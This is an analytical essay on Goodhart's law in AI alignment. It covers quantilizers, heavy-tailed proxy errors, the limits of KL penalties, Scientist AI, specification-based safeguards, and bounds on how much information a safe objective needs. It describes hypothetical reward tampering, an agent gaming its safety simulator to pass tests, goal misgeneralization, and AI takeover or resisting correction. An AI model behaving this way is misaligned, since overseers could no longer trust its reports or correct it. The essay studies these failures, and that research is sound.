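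In adversarial failure, other people exploit the measure. In a well-known story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The applicant who corrected his pupils' answer sheets exploited the city's measure in a similar way. In such cases, the other party's ingenuity matters as well as how strongly the city selects. A city that hires only the top scorer also gives applicants more reason to cheat than one that picks at random from the top half.

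All four failures require a gap between the proxy and true value. If the two were identical, there would be no noise to select for and no way to raise the score without raising true value.

### When the score is true value

One argument for this view doesn't depend on evidence about AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) shows how a benign-sounding goal can go wrong with the example of a system that reduces deadly disease to zero by eliminating all life. If the system scored plans by their true value, this plan would rank near the bottom, and stronger selection would only make it less likely to be chosen. In a quantilizer that ranks plans by true value, the average value of the top fraction q never falls as q shrinks, so thirty bits of selection would be at least as good on average as ten.

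The argument is sound, but it follows from the definition of true value, so it doesn't show whether anyone could build such a system. It also has two limits.

The score has to be accurate wherever the search can reach. Bengio and his colleagues compare training an AI with rewards to training a bear cub with fish. Giving the cub a fish for each trick works well until it grows into a grizzly that can take the fish. The reward was a good measure of everything the cub could do, but it fails once the bear is strong enough to get the fish without doing the trick. An AI whose rewards are numbers in a computer's memory may one day be able to change those numbers directly. An objective that is accurate enough for a weak system may therefore be inadequate for a strong one, and how much information a safe objective would need is itself a hard question.

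A natural remedy is to have the AI treat its objective as an uncertain estimate of what people want and be cautious where it is unsure. Arbital describes how this could fail. Programmers define human values in terms of what is in human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats people's objections as evidence and is careful. Later it scans a brain, resolves its uncertainty and concludes that, on the programmers' definition, it should feed people heroin. When they shout "stop", it learns nothing new, because it is no longer uncertain about what the definition implies. The definition was wrong from the start, but the AI's uncertainty had kept it from acting on the error.

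The argument's other limit is that it covers only the action a search finally chooses, not the process that found the search. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on a video game and rewarded it only for collecting a coin, which was what they wanted it to do. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end anyway. The objective was right, but training had produced an agent that pursued something else. Yudkowsky gave Shah the larger example of natural selection, which optimized humans very hard for passing on their genes but produced people who had no concept of that goal, let alone a desire for it. Shah agreed that this was a fundamental problem that could occur, but not that it almost certainly would.

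People who hold the proxy view can say that the trouble still comes from the agent's wrong goal. This is fair, but it means that writing down the right objective is not enough. Training is also a strong search, and it may produce something dangerous before it reaches a safe result.

### An objective meant to make computation safer

Bengio's own proposal, Scientist AI, relies on the choice of objective. It would answer questions with probabilities and have no goals to pursue in the world. One part, the world model, proposes theories that explain the data. The other estimates the probability that a given answer to a question is correct. The training objective has a single best solution, which is the set of probabilities that follow from the data and the system's starting assumptions. A system that reached this solution could not skew its answers to influence events.

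More computing power should bring the system closer to that solution. In Bengio's summary, Scientist AI becomes "safer and more accurate with additional computing power". He contrasts this with a system that maximizes rewards, which more computing power can help to discover that it could tamper with its rewards. If he is right, developers could optimize as hard as they liked during training, because stronger optimization of this objective would make the system safer.

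*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds two conditions. First, the training data must separate "someone wrote that X" from "X is true", so that the system learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. Second, training must never reward the system for what happens after people use its predictions. The system can predict that an announcement would cause a bank run, but training never rewards it for causing or preventing one.

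The 2026 paper also addresses the danger that training might produce a harmful predictor before it reaches the ideal one. Under its assumptions, at any stage of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The predictors that random initialization could produce can be sorted into groups with similar training loss, which measures how far each predictor is from the ideal. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

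This closely resembles the quantilizer's guarantee, with C in place of 1/q. But 1/q grows with every extra bit of selection, whereas C grows only if training favors dangerous predictors over equally accurate safe ones. If training has no such bias, it can reduce the loss by any amount without weakening the guarantee.

Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both numbers to be small. To cause the kind of harm they consider, a predictor would have to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions, and very few random predictors would do that. Training doesn't directly favor those predictors, because it doesn't take the consequences of predictions into account. These reasons are plausible, but nobody has measured either number for a working system. The guarantee also doesn't cover misuse, mistakes caused by too little data, or agents that people build on top of the predictor.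 The paper gives requirements for separating claims from facts, but no finished method.

A reader of Bengio's summary objected that it draws too sharp a line between agents and systems that only predict. The reader said it would be easy to train a program to rate chess moves, and that calling its outputs "moves" instead of "ratings" would turn it into a player. The reader also worried that several theories might fit the data equally well, and that a superhuman system could then pick among them without anyone noticing.

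Another commenter answered that powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes, even if people try to prevent those outcomes. A truthful predictor's answers don't depend on what people will do with them. This is a good answer if people use the predictions as information. Someone else then asked whether a system trained only for truth could steer the world if people asked it for robot code and installed whatever they got. Nobody in the discussion settled this.

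The question matters more now that Bengio also wants to build agents. In April 2026 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that people could turn the predictor into an agent by asking it how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. But an agent that takes the action with the best estimate is exposed to the optimizer's curse. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a version of this problem, in which a search for good plans finds "false treasures" that exist only in the model, and proposes a model that estimates its own uncertainty as the remedy. An objection on Arbital to this kind of remedy is that a wide enough search will also find the places where the uncertainty estimates are wrong.

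How much this matters depends on how large the remaining errors are, which will be hard to determine without a full-scale version. At the time of the interview, Bengio's organization, LawZero, had raised about $35 million for work that would eventually need billions.

### Checking plans against a specification

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed another approach, called guaranteed safe AI, which puts the safeguard outside the planner. People write a specification of what an AI system must not do, and a world model predicts the effects of each proposed output. A verifier lets an output through only if it can show that the predicted effects meet the specification. The planner's search can be of any strength, provided that the specification and the world model are right.

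The main difficulty is writing the specification. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a foolproof specification might have to spell out an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviors. Legislators have the same trouble with companies, which hire teams of lawyers to find legal ways around the tax code. A planner that searches hard for high-scoring plans that pass the check may well find ones that exploit gaps in the check, as happened in the simulation of automated safety checks described earlier.

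Bengio and his colleagues would limit the probability of harm rather than seek a complete guarantee, as regulators do for aircraft, where the standard for catastrophic failure is less than one per billion flight hours. Their safeguard would block an action if the chance of a violation was too high on any plausible reading of the specification. This makes gaps less likely, but they admit that nobody can yet measure AI risks with anything close to the precision of the aircraft standard. Arbital points out that a system that never underestimates a danger might never be allowed to do anything, and that its programmers might then make exceptions for cases that seem safe, which would create new gaps.

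### Whether small errors are fatal

So far, both sides have mostly assumed that an AI's goals must be almost exactly right if it is going to search very hard. Joe Carlsmith questions this in an essay he wrote shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic. He is responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will produce AI systems with strange, inhuman drives that will lead to catastrophe.

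Carlsmith accepts that extreme optimization for slightly wrong long-term values would create a world that people would find almost worthless, and he thinks current methods are likely to produce values that are at least slightly wrong. But he wants developers to build an AI that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to resist shutdown or seize power, rather than one they could trust to run the future. He thinks the first kind can tolerate more error.

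Carlsmith's reason is that rejecting bad actions is more like classifying than maximizing. A program with a slightly odd concept of a cat can still sort ordinary photographs correctly, but the oddities would matter much more if it had to create the most catlike image possible. He imagines an AI that values "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The AI will sometimes behave strangely, but it won't necessarily lie to take over the world. Two people can also disagree about what honesty requires in far-fetched cases and both still be honest.

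The type of goal matters too. An AI that wants a certain long-term outcome has the usual reason to gather power, but one that asks only whether its next action is honest does not, even if its idea of honesty is slightly wrong. Carlsmith says he has seen arguments that long-term values are fragile, but no comparable argument that a slightly wrong disposition to follow instructions would probably lead to an attempt to seize power.

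In a debate with Yudkowsky, Shah suggested training an AI to do what people would approve of in many everyday situations, such as answering messages. Yudkowsky replied that a task large enough to save the world would be utterly unlike anything in that training. He expected the AI to remain good at optimizing on the new task but stop accepting correction. Shah saw no strong reason to expect either success or failure. Carlsmith is more hopeful, because image classifiers often work well on pictures unlike those they trained on, and current chatbots follow instructions fairly well in new situations. He also thinks developers may be able to make the step from safe situations to dangerous ones smaller than Yudkowsky and Soares assume.

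Carlsmith partly acknowledges a weakness in the comparison with image classifiers, which can fail badly on images designed to fool them. An AI that tries to make as much money as possible, but refuses to do anything dishonest, searches for profitable plans that it considers honest. If dishonest plans pay well, the search may find one that the AI fails to recognize as dishonest. This search is closer to designing an image to fool a classifier than to showing it an unfamiliar photograph.

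Carlsmith considers this one of the two biggest problems for his approach. The other is making the AI's scruples strong enough to outweigh the benefits of seizing power, but not so strong that the AI is too cautious to be useful. He thinks the first problem is worst when an AI has a very large number of ways to take over, because even a perfect human concept of honesty would block only the dishonest ones and leave many others.

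Carlsmith makes a similar point about an AI with exactly the right long-term values. By the usual arguments about AI risk, it would also take over, because it could do more good than imperfect people would. One answer is that a perfectly benevolent takeover is good by definition, since the AI would take any reasonable objection into account. He mentions this answer but is still reluctant to install an AI dictator, "however 'perfect' its motivations".

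He would instead restrict what AI systems can do as well as shape what they want. He is most hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, which would have fewer ways to seize power. He wants these systems' help to find a better way to build superintelligence, because he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to restrain AI systems smarter than people.

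## Which errors in a proxy turn strong selection against its purpose

Every proxy has errors, yet people get good results from exam grades, customer reviews and other imperfect measures. The proxy view therefore needs an account of which errors matter. Researchers have studied the question with a simple model, in which the proxy score U of an action is the sum of its true value V and an error X:

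U = V + X.

People can select only on U. As they select more strongly, V might keep rising, level off, fall back to its starting value, or drop below it. The outcome depends on how common very large errors are and which actions have them.

### Disappointment without harm

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the optimizer's curse, which Arbital combines with Goodhart's law, in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They describe analysts who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. In their simplest example, three options are each worth exactly 0, and each estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so anyone who believes it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With ten options, the average disappointment is 1.54.

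*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that if the estimates are right on average, the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The chosen option has at least as high an estimate as the option that is really best, and at most as high a true value. Its estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's does. For the best option, that excess averages zero, so for the chosen option it averages zero or more.

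But a disappointing choice can still be a good one. Smith and Winkler also tried options worth −1, 0 and 1, with the same errors. The best option gets the highest estimate 73% of the time, so the choice is worth at least 0.46 on average, while a random pick is worth 0. The average disappointment is 0.54, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007 from the 0.22 given by a faulty simulation.

*Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*, an online essay, treats the curse as a reason to expect most alignment proposals to fail under enough optimization. Its author doubts that milder optimization would help, because any preference for higher estimates brings some of the same bias. A commenter imagined an AI that can tell which of two options is better but never estimates how good either one is. Its results can't fall short of its estimates, because it makes none, yet it would choose the same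 actions as an ordinary system. The author agreed that the curse doesn't strictly apply to such a system, but was fairly sure that something like it would, despite knowing of no attempt to prove this. The commenter seems right that falling short of an estimate is harmless in itself. The important question is whether stronger selection lowers the true value of the chosen action.

With bell-curve errors that are independent of true value, it doesn't, as with the teachers whose scores owed as much to luck as to skill. If V and X both average 0 and have equal variance, the expected true value of an action that scores t is

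E[V | U = t] = t × Cov(U, V) / Var(U) = t/2.

The covariance, Cov(U, V), measures how much U and V move together. Here it equals the variance of V, which is half the variance of U. If V and X each have a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of a thousand random actions (10 bits of selection) has an expected true value of about 2.3. The best of a million has about 3.4 and the best of a billion about 4.3, so people never have a reason to select less strongly in this case.

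### Light and heavy tails

*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a forum post by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, explains why errors that follow a bell curve do so little harm. Each step further into the curve's tail cuts the probability by a larger factor, so one extreme value is much rarer than two moderate ones together. A score of 6 with 3 points of value and 3 of error is about 8,000 times as likely as one with 6 points of error and no value. High scores therefore tend to contain a good deal of both value and error.

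Heavy tails reverse this. Thomas and Kwa's post uses a distribution in which the probability of a value x falls like e^(−√|x|). A score of 100 is about 63 times as likely to come entirely from error as to be split evenly between value and error. Very high scores come almost entirely from value or almost entirely from error, and nearly always from error if error has the heavier tail.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) turned this into theorems in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Two of the theorems concern a system that picks at random among all actions that score above a cutoff t, as t rises without limit. Both assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite average.

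The first theorem covers errors whose tails are lighter than any exponential, such as bell-curve errors. If true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected actions grows without limit as the cutoff rises. This is because, for any amount c, actions worth less than c need an error at least one point larger to pass the cutoff than actions worth more than c + 1 do. At a high cutoff, the larger error is so much rarer that almost none of the selected actions are worth less than c.

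The second theorem covers heavy-tailed errors. If the tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t, the average true value of the selected actions falls back to the average of the base distribution. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". For example, if the chance of an error above x falls like 1/x³, an error above 997 is less than 1% more likely than one above 1,000. An action worth 3 points then has almost no advantage over a worthless one in passing a cutoff of 1,000. (The proof also needs a technical condition slightly stronger than a heavy tail.)

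Exponential errors are a borderline case. They count as light-tailed by the usual definition, but each one-point increase in the error makes it less likely by the same factor, however large the error already is. If V follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and X is exponential with a mean of 1, the average true value of the selected actions levels off at 1 as selection gets stronger.

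If true value has a much heavier tail than error, strong selection on the proxy selects almost entirely for value. Heavy tails are therefore dangerous only when they are mainly in the errors.

### A numerical example

Suppose a system uses a proxy to select among plans whose true values are whole numbers. One plan in ten is worth at least 1 point, one in a hundred at least 2, and so on. The proxy scores most plans correctly but overrates one in a thousand by at least 1 point. The chance that it overrates a plan by at least x points is 1/(1,000x³), so it overrates one plan in a million by 10 or more points and one in a billion by 100 or more. It never underrates a plan, and its errors are independent of true value. Its correlation with true value is about 0.99, so it looks excellent.

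| Lowest score accepted | Share of plans accepted | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | all | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1 in 98 | 2.08 |
| 3 | 1 in 950 | 2.98 |
| 4 | 1 in 8,400 | 3.51 |
| 5 | 1 in 52,000 | 2.81 |
| 6 | 1 in 160,000 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1 in 960,000 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 1 in a billion | 0.11 |

Selection works well up to about 13 bits. Beyond that, high scores come mostly from errors, because one plan in a million has an error of 10 points, while only one in ten billion is worth 10 points. At about 30 bits, the selected plans all score at least 100 but are worth hardly more than a random plan. Without errors, selection of the same strength would find plans worth about 9 points.

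Kwa and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where they took the best-scoring of up to 65,536 samples. In most of these, the standard deviation of true value was twice that of the error. With bell-curve errors, true value kept rising as the number of samples grew. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it usually peaked at around a hundred or a thousand samples and then declined. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, selection never raised true value much.

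### Useless and harmful over-optimization

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish two forms of Goodhart's law. In the weak form, further optimization is useless because scores among the top candidates are unrelated to true value. In the strong form, it is harmful because higher scores among the top candidates go with lower true value. When true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, exponential errors produce the weak form, and errors that follow a power law, like those in the table, produce the strong form.

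From the power-law case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rough rule about how small a share of candidates it is safe to select. If the proxy's correlation with true value is ρ, the share should be no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1). With a correlation of 0.9, the smallest safe share is the top 49% or so, and selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is too pessimistic in general because it comes from a case where true value can't exceed 1 and selection soon has little left to gain. For the proxy in the table, it sets the limit at the top 14%, but stronger selection keeps helping until about one plan in 8,400. El-Mhamdi and Hoang themselves find that the harm starts much later when true value has a long tail too. Their more important point is that a high correlation across ordinary cases is not good evidence that strong selection is safe.

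"Harmful" here means worse than stopping sooner. If errors are independent of true value, selecting actions that score above a cutoff can't do worse on average than picking at random, however heavy the tails. This is because a more valuable action can pass the cutoff with a less favorable error, so it is at least as likely to pass as a less valuable one.

A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected to the word "catastrophic" because an outcome no better than average only returns people to where they started. According to the reply, the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", a machine learning term for a model losing an old skill while it learns a new one, and the starting point may itself be terrible, because a random action by a superintelligent system might irreversibly put the world in a random state. How bad the starting point is depends on the base distribution, and a random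 plan from a list of ordinary human plans is much less frightening.

### Low KL divergence is no protection

Language model developers who penalize KL divergence during training hope that keeping the model close to the original will limit how much it exploits errors in its reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail if the rewards of the original model's outputs are heavy-tailed. In that case, for any reward, however high, and any limit on KL divergence, however low, there is a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns that reward while staying within the limit.

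A policy can achieve a high average proxy score with little KL divergence by making extremely high-scoring actions slightly less rare. In the example above, about one plan in 10²¹ scores a million points or more. A policy that produced such a plan one time in 10,000, and otherwise behaved as before, would average over 100 points, compared with 0.11 originally. Its KL divergence would be less than 0.006 bits, because KL divergence is an average over the actions a policy takes, and nearly all of this policy's actions are about as likely as before. Another policy could produce plans worth a trillion points on the proxy one time in a million. Its average score would be at least a million, and its KL divergence would be only about 0.0001 bits. The average true value would still be about 0.11 under both policies.

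A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of 6.6 bits, over a thousand times that of the first policy, so by that measure it is a far stronger optimizer. But it makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as before, while the first policy makes its million-point plans 10¹⁷ times as likely. The quantilizer's cap protects better than a limit on KL divergence because it applies to every plan separately rather than to an average over plans.

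This result concerns which policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed penalty, KL divergence and reward would more likely both keep growing, which might allow true value to rise as well. They are more worried about training that holds KL divergence at a set level, as some developers do. To demonstrate the problem, they trained a small language model this way, adding a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to its reward. The model wrote reasonable text for a while, then filled its answers with "the" as its reward passed a billion. They had added the heavy tail on purpose, and capping the reward would have prevented the problem.

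Another measure, chi-squared divergence, is harder to fool. It is the average, over the new policy's actions, of each action's new probability divided by its old one, minus 1. There is no logarithm to shrink extreme ratios, so it comes to 99 for the quantilizer and about 10 trillion for the policy with the million-point plans. By a standard inequality, the average error can rise by at most

√(chi-squared divergence × variance of the error in the base distribution).

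This limit holds even if the errors depend on true value, provided that their variance is finite. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) proves that training with a chi-squared penalty on how often a policy visits each situation can improve the unknown true reward. In the paper's tests, this penalty often did better than a KL penalty. A commenter on Thomas and Kwa's post notes that the new policy can't make any outcome enormously more likely than it was under the original policy. The method is therefore likely to be useful only if the original policy is already capable. Quantilizers have the same limitation.

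### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in practice by examining two open-source reward models, which score a language model's answers. One had 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, had 7 billion. They gave both models 30,000 strings of random text fragments, and also gave Starling 16,000 answers from a chat model. The smaller model's scores roughly followed a bell curve, as did Starling's scores for the chat answers. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

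Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so the study also searched for text that Starling would score very highly. The best result scored only about 2.2, and the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 19 bits, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. With heavy tails, a policy could gain an enormous amount of average reward at a small KL divergence.

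The evidence is encouraging for chat models, but the tests measured scores, not errors. Kwa and colleagues argue that if the scores are light-tailed, the errors probably are too, since it would be unusual for two heavy-tailed quantities to add up to a light-tailed one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang think heavy-tailed quantities could well combine this way. A plan that scores 5 but does a million points of hidden damage has an error of 1,000,005, although its score looks normal. The heavy tail is in the damage, so testing the scores would not reveal it. The measurements are therefore much less reassuring about plans with large effects on the world, which can do that much damage, than about chat answers, which usually can't.

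Kwa and colleagues also note that other researchers have seen true value fall when they optimized small reward models hard. Light-tailed errors alone shouldn't cause this. Kwa and colleagues' best guess is that the errors weren't independent of true value.

### When errors depend on true value

Independence is a strong assumption. One reader of Thomas and Kwa's post argued that people usually worry about proxies that work in familiar situations and fail elsewhere. The errors in such proxies don't behave like random noise. Smiling faces are normally a sign of happy people, but not in a world with more lifelike dummies than people. An expert can usually judge a research proposal, but perhaps not one written by a superhumanly skilled manipulator.

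Kwa and colleagues show that even a mild form of dependence between the error and the true value can undo the good result for light-tailed errors. In their example, the true value V follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value, and the proxy is perfect for the best actions.

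But strong selection doesn't find those actions. Only about one action in 3.5 million is worth 5 points, while mediocre actions often get errors of 4 or 5 points. Of the actions that score above 5, only about one in 19,000 is really worth that much. As the cutoff rises, the average true value of the selected actions never gets above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It is 1, because an action worth almost 1 needs a slightly smaller error than the other mediocre ones, which makes a large difference at a high cutoff.) If the larger errors had applied to every action, the average true value would have grown without limit. Making the proxy more accurate for the best actions therefore made strong selection worse, because those actions could no longer get large errors that raised their scores. Arbital's example of the losing actions with noisy estimates is similar.

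Selection can also do much worse than a random pick. In an example by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but the errors of worse actions have slightly heavier tails. Strong selection then favors the worst actions, because they are the most likely to have a very large error, and the average true value of the selected actions falls without limit. Someone who checked only the average error and its spread would miss this problem.

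They also simulated a recommendation system whose users get used to whatever it shows them. The proxy used the wrong value for only one number, which set how easily users get used to what they see. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. The version with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986, while the highest true score was 56,539. They note that the model is very simplified and is not strong evidence about real platforms.

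Correlation between a proxy's error and true value doesn't always make strong selection harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies the case where the two are correlated but jointly follow a bell curve. If the proxy was positively correlated with true value to begin with, expected true value keeps rising in proportion to the score, which is why the paper calls this case "benign". This holds even though the correlation between score and true value shrinks to zero among the top candidates, so a vanishing correlation there doesn't prove that selection has stopped working.

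They also redefine the strong form of Goodhart's law as the case where true value falls to its minimum. In their example, true value is never negative and averages 1, and errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest for the least valuable actions. With one choice of settings, the actions that score above 100 are worth about a ten-thousandth of a point on average. The thickness of the tail doesn't determine the damage by itself. A lighter tail makes the result worse in this example, because a large error is then even stronger evidence that the action is nearly worthless.

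### Neglected goals that compete for resources

Errors can also depend on true value for a more ordinary reason. People leave things out of the objective, and those things use the same resources as the things they include. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' interactions, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The designer puts only revenue and interaction quality in the proxy because they are easier to measure.

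Suppose the system starts with 3 points each of revenue and quality and about 6.4 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 18.8. Optimizing the proxy at first raises the total, which reaches its maximum of 20 when all four amounts are 5. Further optimization improves the proxy but lowers the total. The proxy is highest when revenue and quality are about 7.1 each and the other two are 0, which gives a total of 14.1. The error is that the proxy omits diversity and well-being; it contains no random noise or false statement about what people want.

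Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles at the proxy's optimum, everything left out of the proxy falls to its lowest possible level. The harm depends on how low that level is and how much people mind. They also give conditions under which optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually makes things arbitrarily bad. Roughly, any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one quantity left out of the proxy must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns help create these conditions, because each extra unit of what the proxy rewards is worth less than the last.

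A comment under Thomas and Kwa's post called the result unsurprising and perhaps misleading, since real-life improvements often benefit several things at once. The model allows this only while there are resources to spare. *Constructing Goodhart*, another forum post, gives a reason to expect real systems to be near the point where resources run out. Suppose a nail factory's mold is so big that the nails are useless. A smaller mold gives both more nails and better ones, but people usually make such easy improvements early on. The factory then faces a trade-off between the number of nails and their size, so a manager who counts only nails will eventually make them too small.

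Two remedies work in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. One is to hold every neglected quantity constant, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain, but this is hard when nobody can list all the neglected quantities. The other is to revise the proxy regularly so that it rewards whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement only if the system doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world too fast for people to respond. If people combine both remedies and choose the right quantities at each step, the world eventually reaches the best possible state, however far that is from where it started. The danger in this model therefore comes from going too far between corrections.

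### How much this settles

These results favor the proxy view of what causes the danger. Thirty bits of selection can find excellent, average or terrible actions, depending on the proxy's errors. But the models leave out one concern behind the strength view, that a strong search may create new optimizers with their own goals.

The results favor the strength view as a guide to practice. Average accuracy and correlation are poor guides to how a proxy behaves under strong selection, and improving the proxy in the wrong place can make matters worse. Someone who holds the proxy view therefore can't safely assume that a more accurate objective will let them search as hard as they like. The decisive errors may also be too rare to notice. A person who checked a thousand random plans from the numerical example would expect to find about one error, probably of a single point. Until people have evidence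 about the rare cases, limiting the strength of the search is a sensible precaution, even if the objective is the real source of the danger.

The theorems describe what happens as selection becomes unlimited, but a real system needs only selection strong enough for its task. In the numerical example, making errors ten times rarer moves the turning point from about 13 bits to 16 or 17. Moving it to about 30 bits would require errors 10,000 times rarer, with only one plan in ten million containing any error.

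## Whether an objective can be specified well enough for a very capable agent

The proxy view suggests making the objective accurate and then searching as hard as the task requires. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that this plan fails for a sufficiently capable agent, because a safe objective would have to contain more information about what people want than anyone could supply. They prove a lower bound on that information, but the size of the bound depends heavily on a few assumptions.

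### A designer, an agent and an unknown environment

In the model, every outcome has a true value between −1 and 1. An outcome is a whole history, which for a coding agent would include all its future prompts, data and test logs. The designer can't write down the true values exactly, so before anyone knows which environment the agent will face, they give it a proxy that scores outcomes. The agent then learns everything about its environment and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

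Marklund and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy counts power cuts and checks that the code passes simulated safety tests. Most cuts happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so the code still passes. The agent scores very well, but the grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could patch either loophole after finding it, but there may be far too many loopholes to list in advance.

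The paper defines catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. One is the best result from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or people's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The other is the result from an agent that knows its environment perfectly but pursues an arbitrary goal. The paper argues informally that a superintelligent robot with such a goal would rearrange the world into something unrecognizable, with a true value close to zero. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between these baselines, even if nobody dies.

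### The lower bound

The theorem states that

information in a safe proxy ≥ D / A.

A stands for attainability. For each outcome, take the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, and average this over the environments the designer considers possible. A is the figure for the most attainable outcome. D depends on the safety threshold, v, and on m, which is the average true value that the best arbitrary goal would produce, plus half the standard deviation of that value:

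D = v log₂(v/m) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − m)).

This is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and m. It grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome.

A simple case shows why the bound divides by A. Suppose there are a million possible worlds, each with different outcomes the agent could bring about, and the designer doesn't know which world is real. Information about the outcomes in one world doesn't help in another, so the proxy has to contain enough information to find a safe outcome in every world. A is then one in a million, and the proxy needs at least a million times D.

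If the threshold is 0.5, the minimum amounts of information are:

| Attainability (A) | Minimum if m = 0.01 | Minimum if m = 0.0001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 233 bits | 564 bits |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits | 5.6 million bits |
| 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion bits | 5.6 billion bits |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits | 5.6 trillion bits |

The minimum depends most on attainability. Dividing attainability by a thousand multiplies the minimum by a thousand, while dividing m by a hundred multiplies it by only about 2.4.

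The 2.3 billion bits would fit in about 0.3 gigabytes, but all of it has to be information about what people want. If people provide it by choosing between pairs of outcomes, each choice carries at most one bit. At ten seconds a choice, one person would need about 3,200 years of full-time work to provide it all.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that the amount could be much larger, because specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and the designer might have to specify millions or billions of outcomes. But describing an outcome exactly can take far more information than picking out a safe one. A ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits, but if one number in eight would reach somebody helpful, three bits are enough to find one. For D to reach even half a terabyte in the example above, m would need more than two trillion zeros after the decimal point. If an arbitrary goal had a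 one-in-a-million chance of producing a perfect result and was otherwise worth nothing, D would be under five bits.

### Similar outcomes and the size of the bound

The theorem assumes that the true value of each outcome is independent of all the others. An agent that learned it is bad to poison one town's water would then have learned nothing about poisoning the next town's. Developers train AI systems on examples because the systems can usually generalize from them, so this assumption makes the designer's job look much harder than it is.

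A second theorem allows some generalization by grouping outcomes that have the same true value, with values still independent across groups. The bound then uses the attainability of the most attainable group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. In the extreme case, an agent that can't bring about one outcome in a group can't bring about any of the others, so the group is no more attainable than a single outcome.

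This is doubtful for the groups that matter most. Many different histories fit the description "the power stays on and nobody gets hurt". Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each attainable in one environment in a million, independently of the others. The agent can then bring about at least one of them in about 63% of environments. With m at 0.01, the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than four. Four bits might not be enough, but a minimum this low no longer shows that specifying a safe objective is impractical.

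The theorem also covers only objectives that score outcomes without regard to how the agent achieved them. It doesn't cover objectives that score the agent's actions directly, for example by how closely they match a person's. Nor does it cover the objective of Carlsmith's hypothetical AI, which judges its next action only by whether it is honest. Marklund and colleagues point out that people want to score outcomes so they can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it themselves.

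They say their results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce. That claim is too strong, given the assumption about independence. They also acknowledge that many AI systems stop learning before people use them and don't explicitly optimize an objective afterward. They leave the question of whether such systems behave as if they were optimizing one for future work.

### Whether arbitrary goals lead to disaster

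The bound depends on the assumption that a very capable agent with an arbitrary goal would do great damage. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine an extreme version of this claim, the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They call it "extinction-level Goodhart's law" and take no position on whether it is true.

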